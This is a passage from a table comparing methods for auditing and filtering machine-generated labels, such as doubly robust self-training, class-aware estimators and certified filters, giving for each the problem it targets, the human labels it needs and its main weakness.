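| Active inference with some uniform sampling | Imprecise audits | Often fewer than a plain audit | Misses rare, confident mistakes |
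| Doubly robust self-training | Biased pseudo-labels | A random sample of the whole pool | Unstable training |
| Class-aware estimator | Too few examples of rare classes | Some in every class | Hard cases within each class stay missing |
| Softer filter with weights | Questions with no chance of selection | None | Lets in more wrong labels |
| Probabilities in place of hard labels | Weakened effects in later analyses | Some, to check calibration | Fails if the probabilities are miscalibrated |
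| Certified filter | Too many wrong labels among kept cases | A calibration set covering many separate tasks | Skewed selection and unknown errors among dropped cases |
| Separate samples for selection and training | Lucky agreement in votes | None | Wrong majorities |
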